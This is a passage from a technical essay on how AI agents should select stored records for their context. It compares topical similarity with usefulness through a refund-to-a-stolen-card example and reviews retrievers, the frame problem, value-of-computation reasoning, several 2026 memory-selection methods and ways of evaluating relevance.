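The first ten on-topic passages cause about four-fifths of the total damage. Accuracy followed a similar curve in most of the experiments, though usually a less extreme one. In one setting with a 128,000-token context, the first tenth of the on-topic passages caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's loss in accuracy. The rest of that context was a few repeated sentences about grass and sky, which are easier to ignore than anything a real store contains.

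Filtering out on-topic passages afterwards helped mainly by shortening the context. When Gao and colleagues cut a context from about 131,000 tokens to 47,000, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount whether they removed on-topic passages or random ones. Removing on-topic passages was clearly better only when almost none of them remained.

They advise designers to prioritise precision over recall. This is reasonable for questions with one answer in one passage, like the ones they tested. For a refund, it would make the agent more likely to miss context it needs. Changing k, the number of passages retrieved, can reduce either missing or irrelevant context only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a different ranking.

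### Retrievers trained for reasoning

Embedding models can be trained to rank text by something other than topical similarity. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on cases where relevance depends on "latent inferential links" that a reader has to work out. The main benchmark for this, BRIGHT, takes many of its questions from the StackExchange websites and counts a page as relevant if a good answer there relied on it. Systems are scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores when relevant pages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

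An ordinary embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, scores 18.7. In *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) raised this to 30.5 by training the model on fewer than 5,000 additional queries. A standard training method reached 30.1 with the same queries, so the examples mattered much more than the new method. The score on psychology questions nearly doubled, but the score on programming puzzles fell from 21.2 to 13.8. Larger systems do better. In December 2025, the *INF-X-Retriever* team reported 63.4 for its system, which combines a retriever with a "query aligner".

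Training changes what these retrievers' similarity scores measure. If a model learns to place a question near the pages that helped somebody answer it, its cosine score estimates something closer to a page's usefulness than to how well its subject matches the question. Defenders of similarity can still fairly claim the results as a success, because these retrievers work by comparing vectors.

The difference between retrievers is large enough to affect how InMind's results should be read. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended part of BRIGHT by having experts divide each of 739 questions into the separate points that a good answer needs. On a score that rewards covering different points, the best reasoning-trained retriever reached 68.0, compared with 45.8 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 40.3 for BM25. InMind used text-embedding-3-large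 as the larger of its embedding models and tested no reasoning-trained retriever. Such a retriever might connect almonds with macarons more often, but training for reasoning doesn't guarantee this. ReasonIR-8B also had such training and scored only 41.0 in Zhao and colleagues' test.

An agent that writes its own searches can make up for much of a retriever's weakness. When Zhao and colleagues let GPT-5-mini decide when to stop searching, its answers averaged 4.42 out of 5 with BM25 and 4.43 with the best retriever. It took 5.7 rounds of searching with BM25 and 5.1 with the best retriever. The agent could put the right technical terms into its later queries, and BM25, which matches words, then worked well.

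Repeated searching can also fail. In one run, twelve rounds filled 60 result slots with only 28 different documents. In another, the agent spent all seven rounds on one half of a two-part question about climate data. *AgentIR* (2026) describes giving the retriever more information by embedding the agent's reasoning together with its query. In its example, an agent was searching for a composer who worked in a backroom studio. Given only the query, a conventional retriever looked for video game studios, but the reasoning made clear that the agent was looking for a musician.

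The questions in Zhao and colleagues' test average 131 words and describe a problem in detail. The request "Refund order 4417" has only three words, and training cannot enable a retriever to infer which card was used to pay for that order.

### Where similarity is a good guide

Similarity works well when the needed information is named in the request. On the direct questions in InMind, plain retrieval with the larger embedding led to a correct answer 97.6% of the time. Wording still matters, since the figure for BM25 on the same questions was only 53.6%. The number of records required also matters. In the memory tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues described earlier, ranking the right person's records by similarity put only about half of the required ones in the top twenty.

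Topical similarity is also a reasonable guide for research, where the person describes a problem at length and the agent can read, learn the vocabulary and search again. If the agent misses a document, it usually needs only another round of searching, and it often has some sign that its answer is incomplete.

The evidence is much less favourable when the request names an action and the danger comes from a fact about something the action affects. A user who writes only "refund this order", "plan this trip" or "suggest a recipe" hasn't mentioned the stolen card, the pending application or the allergy. The user may not know that the fact matters, and an agent without it may see no reason to keep looking.

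Even for these tasks, the record usually resembles some question, though not the one the user asked. A refund raises at least three:

| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which card paid for order 4417? | The order's payment entry |
| Has anyone reported the card ending 0932 stolen? | F, the theft report |
| Where may the shop send refunds today? | D, the current policy |

A search using the second question would probably rank the theft report first, and an exact search for the card number would also find it. The shop's developer can write these questions once, because every refund raises them. A model could suggest others, as it would have to for lilies and cats, and a short profile could cover lasting facts about a customer. If none of these covers a danger, the agent would still find it only if it happened to resemble the request.

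## Can usefulness be judged before a record is read?

The strongest practical defence of topical similarity is that a system can't tell whether a record would change a decision without reading it, and a system that read every record wouldn't need to select any. A retriever can compare vectors without working out what any record means for the pending action. Defenders of topical similarity can therefore accept that usefulness is the better standard and still argue that no system can apply it to fifty thousand records.

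The argument applies only if a system does all its reading after the request arrives and reads the records in full. A system could also read the records beforehand, or read short labels instead of the records. Several recent methods use approaches like these, though the underlying problem is older than language models.

### Three robots and a bomb

In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified the frame problem, which is how to describe an action's effects in logic without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers later used the name for the broader problem of how a reasoner can consider what matters to an action without first considering everything that doesn't.

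Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates the broader problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knew the bomb was on the wagon too, but failed to infer that it would come along. The second robot deduces the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant, and is still sitting outside the room, "busily ignoring some thousands of implications", when the bomb explodes.

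The third robot is like an agent that reads the whole store to decide which records to leave out. Dennett concludes that an intelligent system has to work with a portion of its knowledge that is "well-chosen, but not chosen by exhaustive consideration". One attempt he discusses gives a machine scripts for common situations. In his view, the scripts solve the likely frame problems in advance and work until something happens that they don't cover. Similarly, a shop that writes a fixed list of questions for every refund prepares for the likely cases, but the list may fail in a case it doesn't cover.

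The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought relevance was hard to judge in advance because anything could turn out to be relevant to an action. Fast search doesn't solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* points out that a search engine can find every page mentioning both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but how a reasoner could work out that bananas and mandolins matter to its task is a mystery. Fodor also rejected the reply that people get by with rough shortcuts, because a shortcut must still set a boundary on what counts as relevant, which was the original problem.

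Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, reply that nobody considers all the relevant evidence. In their example, someone cooking for Granny remembers that she likes Italian food and chooses osso bucco, without recalling her remark that good veal is impossible to find. Sperber and Wilson think this is reasonable, because remembering everything would take more effort than it was worth. They accept that a mind can't know whether information is relevant before processing it, and suggest that it start with whatever comes most easily and continue while the results justify the effort.

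This is a good theoretical defence of a first filter that takes little computation, but it depends on a connection between ease and relevance. Sperber and Wilson say that without one, what comes easily to mind would almost never be relevant. Evolution and learning have connected the two in people, but only the training of the embedding model can do so in a retriever. The results on allergies and macaron recipes suggest that ordinary training connects texts on the same subject much better than it connects facts with their consequences. Sperber and Wilson also concede that their strategy would abandon some lines of thought "with great hidden potential".

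### What is worth computing?

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the problem of when to stop thinking a mathematical form in 1991. Howard's value of information applies to facts from outside, and they extended the idea to what a reasoner would learn by computing. Reading a stored record fits their framework well, since the system already has the information but must do some work to use it. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains their definition, the value of a computation c for an agent with beliefs b is

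$$\text{VOC}(c, b) = E[\text{improvement in the decision}] - E[\text{cost of computing}]$$

Both terms assume that the agent chooses any further computations optimally. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and acts.

In the refund example, suppose that one unit of value is one dollar, that reading costs $8 per million tokens, and that each of the fifty thousand records has 200 tokens. If every stolen card has a theft report, finding the report whenever it exists is worth $4.00 per refund, as before. The agent can read every record or only the top twenty results of a similarity search. In the InMind tests, plain retrieval brought the needed fact into the context for about 6% of indirect requests and led to correct answers on about 98% of direct questions. The table uses these figures as the chance of finding the report.

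| What the agent reads | Chance of finding the report | Expected benefit | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Top twenty for "Refund order 4417" | 6% | $0.24 | $0.03 | $0.21 |
| Top twenty for "Is the card ending 0932 stolen?" | 98% | $3.92 | $0.03 | $3.89 |
| All fifty thousand records | 100% | $4.00 | $80.00 | −$76.00 |

The agent can still choose sensibly among these options before reading the report, because it needs only an estimate of how often each kind of search succeeds. It can get such estimates from earlier cases. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* mentions several lines of work that used offline learning to guide computation in this way.

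But choosing computations is itself a computation, so an agent could spend all its time deciding what to think about, like Dennett's third robot. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, but some deliberation about what to compute can still work better than either none or an exhaustive search. A common "myopic" approximation counts only the immediate benefit of the next computation. A myopic agent would see no reason to open the first of two files that are useful only together, such as the shop's payment records and its list of stolen cards.

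### Scoring a record by its effect on the answer

The most direct way to measure a record's effect is to show it to the model and see what changes. Kim (2026), in *Entropic Context Shaping*, defines the usefulness of a record u, given a context C and the correct answer a*, as

$$U(u; C, a^*) = \log P_{C \cup u}(a^*) - \log P_C(a^*) - \lambda |u|$$

The first two terms compare the model's probability for the correct answer with and without the record. The last penalizes length. In Kim's example, the question is where the 2021 Super Bowl took place, and the answer is Tampa. Suppose a passage naming Tampa raises that answer's probability from 10% to 60%. Ignoring length, the passage scores log 6, or about 1.8. A false passage naming Glendale might lower the probability to 2% and score about −1.6. Both passages change the probability a lot, so only the sign of the score shows which one helped.

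Determining the sign requires the correct answer, which an agent usually doesn't have when it chooses its context. Kim's substitute is to ask the model whether the passage is accurate, based on its training. This may work for facts about the Super Bowl, but no model's training data shows whether a particular customer's card is stolen. The substitute is therefore weakest for private and recent facts, which are the main reason for having a store.

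Kim tested the method on two sets of long conversations. It had to pick out the parts containing the evidence for an answer, which were single turns in one set and whole sessions of about 6,000 tokens in the other. Because the method always selected as many items as the question needed, its F1 score is the share of selected items that were correct.

| Method | Single turns | Whole sessions |
|---|---|---|
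| Entropic Context Shaping, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.265 | 0.139 |
| Entropic Context Shaping, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.020 | 0.152 |
| Word matching | 0.154 | 0.649 |
| Embedding similarity | – | 0.591 |
| Random choice | 0.003 | 0.024 |

The method beat word matching in one of four comparisons and did much worse in the other three. Kim suggests that the irrelevant parts of a long session hide the effect of the useful part, and that some models' probabilities are less informative than others'.

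These results may not concern usefulness. Kim's analysis describes the tested score as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the record. This measures how much the record changes the predictions and is never negative, so the Glendale passage could score as well as the Tampa one, and the email asking the shop to send refunds to a new account could score very highly.

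Kim also proves that a record unrelated to the task will barely shift the model's predictions, but the proof assumes that the model treats unrelated text as unrelated. Real models often don't. For example, random chat histories made Gemini 2.5 Pro perform worse.

The method has to run the model once for every candidate record. Caching lets the model reuse its processing of the existing context, but it still has to read each new candidate, so scoring the whole store would require about ten million tokens for a single refund. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It makes more sense for labeling solved cases, where the correct answer is available and a developer can use the scores to train a faster retriever.

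### A second reader for the first fifty

A cheaper compromise is to let similarity pick some candidates and have a language model read only those. Guan, Zhao and Deng (2026), in *Decision-Aware Memory Cards*, have a model estimate what an agent would do with and without each candidate. The model then rates the candidate from 0 to 1 on four points, and the system combines the ratings with a small penalty for length:

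$$s = 0.34\,(\text{change of action}) + 0.26\,(\text{necessity}) + 0.28\,(\text{better outcome}) - 0.22\,(\text{risk of harm}) - 0.08\,(\text{cost})$$

The system rewrites the best records as short "memory cards". Each card states when to consult it, the evidence, the suggested action, the danger of ignoring it and the limits on when it applies.

The formula mixes usefulness with influence. Suppose a judge predicts that the fraudulent email would change the agent's action, wouldn't help and would certainly do harm. At 200 tokens, the email scores 0.34 − 0.22 − 0.03, or about 0.09. The general article on refunds, which changes nothing, scores about −0.02. The email therefore ranks above the article even though the judge made no mistake. Guan and colleagues chose the weights in advance rather than learning them from results. In their tests with harmful context, the system selected outdated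 records in about 70% of cases, although it always ranked the correct record ahead of them.

Their best result is on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, where the system had to find the files that needed changing. BM25 put a correct file first in 58% of the tasks. After Qwen3.6-Plus read and re-ranked BM25's top fifty files for each task, this rose to 78%. But the share of tasks with any correct file in the top twenty stayed at 80%, and re-ranking couldn't recover a file that BM25 had left out of the fifty.

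A version that estimated usefulness with a fixed formula, without a language model, put a correct file first in only 26% of tasks. This result supports the defenders of similarity, because a crude estimate of usefulness did worse than a good measure of similarity, which is simpler, even though usefulness is the right quantity to estimate. Guan and colleagues also used 1,400 judgments by Claude Opus 4.7 to train small, fast rankers, but the rankers did worse than plain retrieval on both sets of artificial tasks at the main budget of 120 tokens.

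On the harder of those two sets, with room for 400 tokens of context, the full method had an F1 of 0.245, compared with 0.373 for plain retrieval. About a fifth of the records it selected were needed, and it found about a third of the needed records. When the researchers removed the method's top-ranked record, F1 fell to zero, compared with 0.205 when they removed a record at random. They present this as evidence that the top record was critical to the action. But F1 only compares the selected records with a list of needed ones, so the fall shows that the method had found hardly any other needed records, not that an agent acted worse.

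Reading fifty 200-token records would cost the shop about 8 cents, plus the cost of the instructions and the judge's responses. That is worth paying if the theft report is among the fifty. But the report shares no important words with "Refund order 4417", so BM25 would probably leave it out of the records passed to the judge.

### Learning from past use

Agents often keep general lessons, such as a rule for repairing a certain kind of program, as well as facts. The same lesson can apply to many tasks, so a system can learn when it helps. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscernMem, a method that learns when memories help in teams of agents, where each memory is a rule belonging to one role.

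After the team finishes a task, the system runs the task again twice for each rule it used, once with only that rule and once with no rules. For a task q and a rule m, the rule's effect is

$$\Delta(q) = s(q; m) - s(q; \varnothing)$$

where s is the team's score. If the rule did harm, a language model checks whether the team applied it in the wrong situation or the rule itself was faulty. In the first case, the system can add a condition for avoiding the rule. In the second, it tries to repair the rule and tests the new version on earlier tasks. When a rule has helped on enough different tasks, the system extends the conditions for using it.

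For a new task, the retriever still filters by similarity first, but it compares the current situation with each rule and the conditions under which the rule is useful. It passes up to three candidates to a language model, which selects at most one. The agent receives the selected rule with its conditions, so it can judge whether the rule applies. DiscernMem thus uses experiments to build a small version of the index by use that Patrick Wilson imagined.

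Its scores measure usefulness more directly than Kim's or Guan and colleagues', because a rule that changes the team's behaviour for the worse gets a negative score. The gains are real but mostly modest. With Qwen3-4B as the model, Hao and colleagues tested three kinds of agent team on question answering, programming and planning:

| Team | No memory | Best other method | DiscernMem |
|---|---|---|---|
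| AutoGen | 45.97 | 58.33 | 59.03 |
| CAMEL | 45.54 | 56.42 | 56.93 |
| MacNet | 42.45 | 55.35 | 59.67 |

To isolate the effect of the conditions of use, the researchers hid them from the agents, left them out of the search, and stopped matching rules to roles. Scores fell by 1.75 points on planning and 1.15 on programming. Accepting repairs without testing them lowered scores more, by 2.84 and 1.85 points.

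The method judges usefulness after earlier tasks instead of at the moment of decision. This can take a lot of work, since testing the repairs to one faulty rule can require up to 36 runs of the whole team. It also requires tasks that a system can repeat and score automatically. A shop can't repeat a payment to a thief to test whether a rule would have helped, although it could build a simulation from old cases. Because the replays test each rule alone, a rule that helps only in combination with another can look useless. Avoidance conditions are also permanent, so one that is too broad will keep excluding a good rule.

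The theft report has no history of use, because it concerns a single card and may matter only once. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey that judges memory by whether it improves later actions, notes that records of particular events are especially valuable when the events are rare. A method that relies on past results has the least evidence about these records. It could still learn the general rule that an agent should look for theft reports before paying refunds, which would help the agent find a report that nobody has used before.

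### Reading the labels

A library user can rule out most books from their catalogue entries. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) tests whether an agent can do something similar with records it must not use. In the paper's example, a user plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it. An agent that finds only the plan may answer as if the hike were still on. The paper calls the cancelled plan a "forbidding record" because using it would make the answer wrong.

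The agent saw a summary of the store before retrieving anything. The summary counted the current, replaced, withdrawn and expired records and listed the names of the facts, such as "hiking preference", without their contents. The researchers put each of 148 questions to three versions of a store. One version showed the trip as going ahead, another showed that the user had cancelled it, and the third had no record of it, so the wording of the question gave no clue to the answer.

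Each reader's score is the chance that it rated a case with a forbidding record as more likely to have one than a case without. Guessing would score 0.5. Five language models scored between 0.76 and 0.85, and a simple lookup that compared the question with the names of replaced facts by cosine similarity scored 0.77. When the summary also named the withdrawn and expired facts, the lookup scored 0.88 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.91.

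So similarity did nearly as well as a strong model when it had suitable labels to compare. The lookup did worse on long lists. For replaced facts, its score fell from 0.92 to 0.74 when the list was lengthened to sixty names, and two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, then scored 0.13 to 0.14 higher than it did.

Labels also helped with retrieval. Among 104 questions whose stores held a forbidding record, an ordinary search for five records found that record 54 times. Using labels to add the outdated records whose names matched the question raised this to 85 times (82%), while the average number of records rose only from 5.00 to about 5.4. Ordinary similarity search with the same extra space found 54% of the forbidding records. A search that kept only the newest record for each fact found 23% of them and none of the withdrawn plans.

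The method needs very little reading at request time, but it depends on correct labels. The memory system FR-Bank marked 5,968 records as out of date when only about 102 were. On a related set of questions, the lookup's score fell from 0.75 to 0.59 with FR-Bank's own labels, and Haiku 4.5's fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

Mullick and Tüzün didn't test whether the agents gave better answers, and their stores belong to 40 invented people. Their score measures whether a reader can detect an outdated record, which is narrower than usefulness or influence. Their questions also concern the same subject as the record, even when they share no words with its name. An agent asked about a hike would naturally look under a label about hiking, but an agent told to "Refund order 4417" wouldn't look under a label about stolen cards unless it thought to check the card. A count of stolen cards wouldn't show whether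 this customer's card is one of them.

### Admitting everything

With a long enough context, the system could give the agent's model every record and let it identify the relevant ones. The system would no longer have to judge a record's usefulness before it is read, but the model would have to ignore the irrelevant records. This approach also has an advantage over methods that score records separately, because the model can connect any two records in its context.

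A context of one million tokens would hold about 5,000 of the shop's records, a tenth of the store. The shop could split the store into ten parts and read each in a separate call, for the same $80. But if the payment record and the theft report were in different parts, neither call would reveal the danger. The shop could avoid this by including the order's payment record in every call, but only if it had already realised that the card might matter.

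Evidence on accuracy with very long inputs is mixed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* reports that performance can drop sharply depending on the length of the input, the position of the evidence and the difficulty of the task, even within the supported window, but that long contexts remain competitive with memory systems on some tasks. Mullick and Tüzün cite MemoryAgentBench results on multi-step questions involving conflicting facts, where no memory system got more than 7% right and the best long-context model got 28%. On these questions, selection reduced accuracy more than length did, though neither approach was reliable.

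Xiang, Chen and colleagues tested remembered preferences and found that giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash the full conversation worked better than plain retrieval for personalisation, but worse when a preference conflicted with evidence. Experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that context length itself can hurt performance. None of these comparisons tests the strongest current models over a full million tokens, and length may well hurt those models less.

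The system would have to remove inadmissible records before the model saw them, even if the model read everything perfectly. For a single customer or project, though, including every admissible record is often sensible, since it uses few resources and omits no needed record.

### When similarity should go first

The methods differ mainly in how much a model has to read when a request arrives, and in what has to be in place beforehand:

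| Method | What a model reads for one refund | What it needs beforehand | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic Context Shaping | Every candidate | The correct answer | Usefulness as defined, influence as tested |
| Decision-Aware Memory Cards | The first fifty candidates | A filter that keeps the right record | A mixture of both |
| DiscernMem | Up to three rules | Tasks that can be repeated and scored | Usefulness in past tasks |
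| Store summary | Names and counts, or nothing with a lookup | Accurate labels | Presence of an outdated record |
| Long context | Everything that fits | Enough room and money | Neither |

Similarity is defensible as a first filter when the expected loss from the records it misses is smaller than the cost of looking further. Suppose that a filter keeps the needed record with probability r, that the danger is present with probability p, and that missing it causes a loss L. Reading everything, at a cost K, is better than relying on the filter only if

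$$(1 - r) \times p \times L > K$$

With p at 2% and K at $80, a filter that keeps the record 98% of the time is good enough for losses up to about $200,000, while one that keeps it 6% of the time is good enough only up to about $4,300. The shop can therefore rely on similarity for a $30 refund even with a poor filter, but a bank releasing a large loan can't. These figures assume that a model that reads everything will detect the danger. They also leave out searching again with a better question, which is nearly always cheaper than reading the whole store.

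The value of r depends on what the retriever compares. It is high when the request names the subject of the needed record, and can be high when someone has labelled records by the situations in which they matter. Starting with similarity is also safer if the agent can tell when a record is missing. For example, an agent may notice that it can't find which card was charged for an order, and can then search again.

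The filter is most likely to drop a relevant record when its connection to the request depends on a fact the request doesn't mention, as with the stolen card, or when two records matter only together. A more careful judge at the second stage won't fix this, because the record never reaches the judge. For actions that are hard to reverse, the system should therefore look up the people, accounts and objects the action affects, regardless of similarity scores.

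The shop can't calculate r from the records the filter returned, because they don't include the misses. Reading the whole store for randomly chosen refunds would reveal some misses, but because one refund in fifty is a theft, it would cost about $4,000 for each theft in the sample. The shop could spend less by starting with refunds that led to complaints and checking whether the store had contained a warning and, if so, where it ranked, but this wouldn't reveal mistakes that no customer noticed.

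## How could a standard of relevance be tested?

For the request "Refund order 4417", the retriever with k = 3 returned the general article (A), the replaced policy (B) and another customer's note (C). The agent needed the current policy (D), which determines where the money may go, and the theft report (F), which is a reason not to send it. The table scores that selection and two others by topic, need and admissibility.

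| Records admitted | On the topic | Needed records found | Inadmissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 |
| A, D, E | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0, with E unresolved |
| A, D, F | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 |

The retriever's choice has a perfect precision of 3/3 but is the worst of the three by need and by admissibility. Each column measures only how well a choice meets one standard, which can't show that the standard is the right one. To compare the standards, a researcher needs evidence that doesn't presuppose any of them, such as people's considered judgments or the results of the agent's actions.

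### Asking people

In the 1953 comparison of two indexing systems, the two groups of judges tried to reconcile their lists of relevant documents and still agreed on only 30.9%. In a 2007 review that also covers later experiments, Saracevic finds that the overlap between judges tends to stay near that figure. It can reach 80% or more among experts in laboratory conditions, and it falls with every judge added. People who know less about a subject mark more documents as relevant.

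Cleverdon and Voorhees found that disagreement among judges has little effect on how retrieval systems rank on average. Saracevic found only six studies of the question in four decades, and he reports two exceptions. The ranking of systems was much less stable for individual queries, and it changed when Voorhees counted only highly relevant documents. Averaging over many queries cancels out much of the judges' disagreement, but an average is little help to a shop that wants to know whether its agent will find the one record that decides a particular refund.

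The laboratory tests assume that relevance is topical, yes-or-no, independent of other documents, stable over time, and consistent between judges. According to Saracevic, experiments have contradicted all five assumptions, although tests built on them have greatly improved search. The theft report violates at least four. It is off topic, it matters far more than the other records, its importance depends on the payment record, and it loses most of its value once the agent has paid.

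Researchers could instead ask judges, for example, whether the agent would act worse without the record. That would test situational relevance, but the judges would have to know how refunds work and check which card paid for the order. Most of the people in the experiments Saracevic reviews were students. At thirty seconds a record, one person would also need more than 400 hours to judge the shop's fifty thousand records for a single refund.

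### Language models as judges

A language model could read the whole store for about $80, at the prices assumed earlier. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) reports that replacing human judgments with a model's usually leaves the ranking of retrieval systems much the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.8 or higher. Tau compares how the two rankings order each pair of systems, and is 1 when the rankings are identical.

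*Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) splits the judgment of relevance into four criteria. A model grades each passage from 0 to 3 on how exactly it answers the query, how much of it concerns the query, whether it is on the same subject, and whether it gives useful background. A second prompt combines the four grades into one label. Llama 3 8B, a small model, judged 4,414 query-passage pairs this way. The ranking of retrieval systems based on its labels had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking based on human labels.

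The individual labels were much worse, with only 39% matching the human ones. The model called 2,213 passages highly relevant, but human judges had given that label to only 596 of them and had called 692 irrelevant. These errors have little effect on the ranking because the model overrates every system by about the same amount. If a judge adds 0.2 to all scores, a system that deserves 0.5 still ranks below one that deserves 0.6.

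On the same queries, the grade for subject alone ranked the systems as accurately as the grades for all four relevance criteria together, and it was nearly as accurate on two older collections. This is only weak evidence for topical relevance, because the human labels rated how well a passage answered a query, and none of the four criteria covered whether the passage would change what somebody does.

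Leniency is a more serious problem when it favours some records over others. Mackenzie (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that models consistently overrate passages that don't meet the need, often with high confidence, and that a passage's length and surface wording can affect its score. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites experiments in which adding a query's words to irrelevant documents raised their labels. This bias would raise the scores of a retriever that matches words, and of a fraudulent email filled with the word "refund".

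Models also tend to favour results from their own model family. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used models that re-sort search results as judges, and they rated their own results highest, followed by those of related models. If the shop used one model both to choose records and to grade the choice, the grade would partly measure the model's agreement with itself.

Whether a model judge is good enough depends on the measure used to compare systems. *NormasTCU* (2026) tested model judges on specialised documents in Brazilian Portuguese. It concludes that they are adequate for comparing systems on scores that reward putting relevant documents near the top, but not for comparing precision or recall in the first ten results.

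Judges of finished answers can also be unreliable. In *Causal Memory Policy*, a model scored the same fifty answers twenty times, and the share it marked correct ranged from 30% to 38%. Depending on the memory policy, between 11% and 65% of the answers it marked correct were refusals, so a retriever that finds nothing could score well with such a judge.

*LLMs as Assessors* describes a compromise in which the model's judgments are used where it is confident and people judge the rest. This would save most of the work, but it would miss the confident mistakes that Mackenzie found.

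### Needed records by proof

When records are logical statements, a program can work out which ones matter without a judge. Kandefer and Shapiro, in *An F-Measure for Context-based Information Retrieval*, proposed two ways to do this for reasoning systems. Each produces a list of relevant statements and compares it with the retrieved ones, using the F1 score, where r is recall and p is precision:

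$$F = \frac{2rp}{r + p}$$

The first method follows relevance theory. A stored statement is relevant if it contradicts or strengthens something in the agent's input, or if the statement and the input together yield a new conclusion. The second method, "distance from the optimal", starts from the task. The program runs the question through a reasoner that has the entire store, and finds the smallest sets of stored statements that prove the answer. These sets are much like Cooper's minimal sets.

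In their example, a system must work out whether an object can be pulled. The input describes an object joined by its tip to a drawer. Four of the seven stored statements complete the proof: the object is blunt, it is conical, a blunt cone joined by its tip to a drawer is a handle, and handles can be pulled. A fifth statement, that drawers contain items, is relevant by the first method because it leads to a new conclusion, but it isn't necessary for the proof.

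| Statements retrieved | F by relevance theory | F by distance from the optimal |
|---|---|---|
| The four in the proof | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| The same four and one unneeded rule | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Three of the four and two others | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The third set lacks the rule for recognising a handle, so it isn't enough to answer the question. The first method still gives it the same score as a set that is. This is one of Kandefer and Shapiro's reasons for preferring the second method, which ranks the third set last.

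Even 0.67 is too high a score for a set that fails. In *Causal Memory Policy*'s tests on long conversations, the share of correct answers stayed near 0.2 as long as any needed record was missing and rose to 0.73 when all of them were present. A score for an agent's context should therefore give little credit for including only some of the needed records.

Both methods need a reasoner that can work through the whole store, and Kandefer and Shapiro note that about 100,000 statements already cause problems for some tasks. Like Cooper's definition, they suit few business records. The second method is still useful for building test cases, because a developer can write a refund request whose right outcome depends on two particular records and then check whether a retriever returns both.

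### Counting successes

A developer could also ignore the individual records and count how often the agent completes its task. This count reflects every step between the store and the action, including whether the model interpreted the records correctly, but it doesn't show which step succeeded or failed.

*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) tested three memory systems in four configurations on 500 software repairs. An agent built on GPT-6 Luna attempted every repair four times with each configuration and four times without memory. It succeeded in 73.0% of attempts without memory and in 72.7% to 73.4% with it. The largest difference, 0.4 percentage points, was smaller than the variation between the four runs without memory. Memory raised the cost of an attempt by 9% to 293%, depending on the system.

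These figures make the memories look useless, so Xu and colleagues built MemUse to find out what had happened to them. In MemUse, a second model reads the log of an episode and rates whether each delivered entry was relevant, accurate and new, whether the agent acted on it, and whether that helped. Most delivered entries were irrelevant, and 51% to 80% of the relevant ones went unused. Of the 714 entries the agent acted on, 421 helped, 16 did harm, and the rest made no difference or had an unclear effect.

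An entry's effect often didn't match the outcome of the task. Memory helped in 383 scored episodes, but the agent still failed in 89 of them (23.2%). In one of these, a stored card led the agent to a repair that worked, but the agent left a second error unfixed. Memory did harm in 16 episodes, and the agent still succeeded in 5 of them, including one in which a stored skill sent it to the wrong component first. Much of the help was unnecessary, since 260 of the 383 episodes involved repairs that the agent completed every time without memory.

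The accuracy of an entry didn't reliably predict its effect either. Only 3 of the 16 harmful entries contradicted the evidence in the log. Another 10 entries contradicted it but moved the work forward, in one case because testing a wrong fix exposed the real fault. Sperber and Wilson's jealous husband likewise reached a truth through a false guess.

MemUse has limits as a test of relevance. Its judge is a language model, which in this experiment also had the correct repair for comparison. Its verdicts describe what followed from an entry, but don't establish what would have happened without it. MemUse rates only what the agent received, so a theft report that was never retrieved from the store would get no verdict.

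A success rate may take many trials to reveal rare dangers. If 2% of refunds would go to stolen cards, a random test of 100 refunds has about a 13% chance of including none of them. A success rate also counts a needless delay and a payment to a thief as equal failures. Averaging the payoffs would correct this, but someone must first put a number on each kind of harm.

### Removing a record and running again

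A more direct way to find out whether a record affected an action is to run the agent again without it. If M is the set of admitted records and v(M) is the average result over several runs, the effect of record i is

$$d_i = v(M) - v(M \setminus \{i\})$$

With twenty records in the context, the experiment needs 21 batches of runs. It measures what each record contributes given all the others, which can be misleading when records overlap or depend on one another.

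Suppose the shop's old rule appears in both policy B and an outdated FAQ. An agent that sees either or both sends some refunds to the wrong card and loses 6 units on average. Removing only one of them changes nothing because the other has the same effect, so the test makes both look harmless.

The opposite happens with the payment list and the list of stolen cards, which are worth 4.0 units together and nothing alone. Removing either one loses the full 4.0, so their scores on the test add up to 8.0.

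A record's Shapley share, a measure from game theory, is its average contribution over all the orders in which the records could arrive. With B and the other record, whichever arrives first causes the loss of 6 and the second adds nothing, so each record's share is (−6 + 0) / 2 = −3. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that any two interchangeable harmful records each get half the harm. With the two lists, whichever arrives second completes the warning and adds 4.0, so each list gets 2.0.

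| Pair of records | Each added alone | Each removed from the pair | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the old rule | −6 | 0 | −3 |
| Payment list and stolen-card list | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For K records, the general formula is

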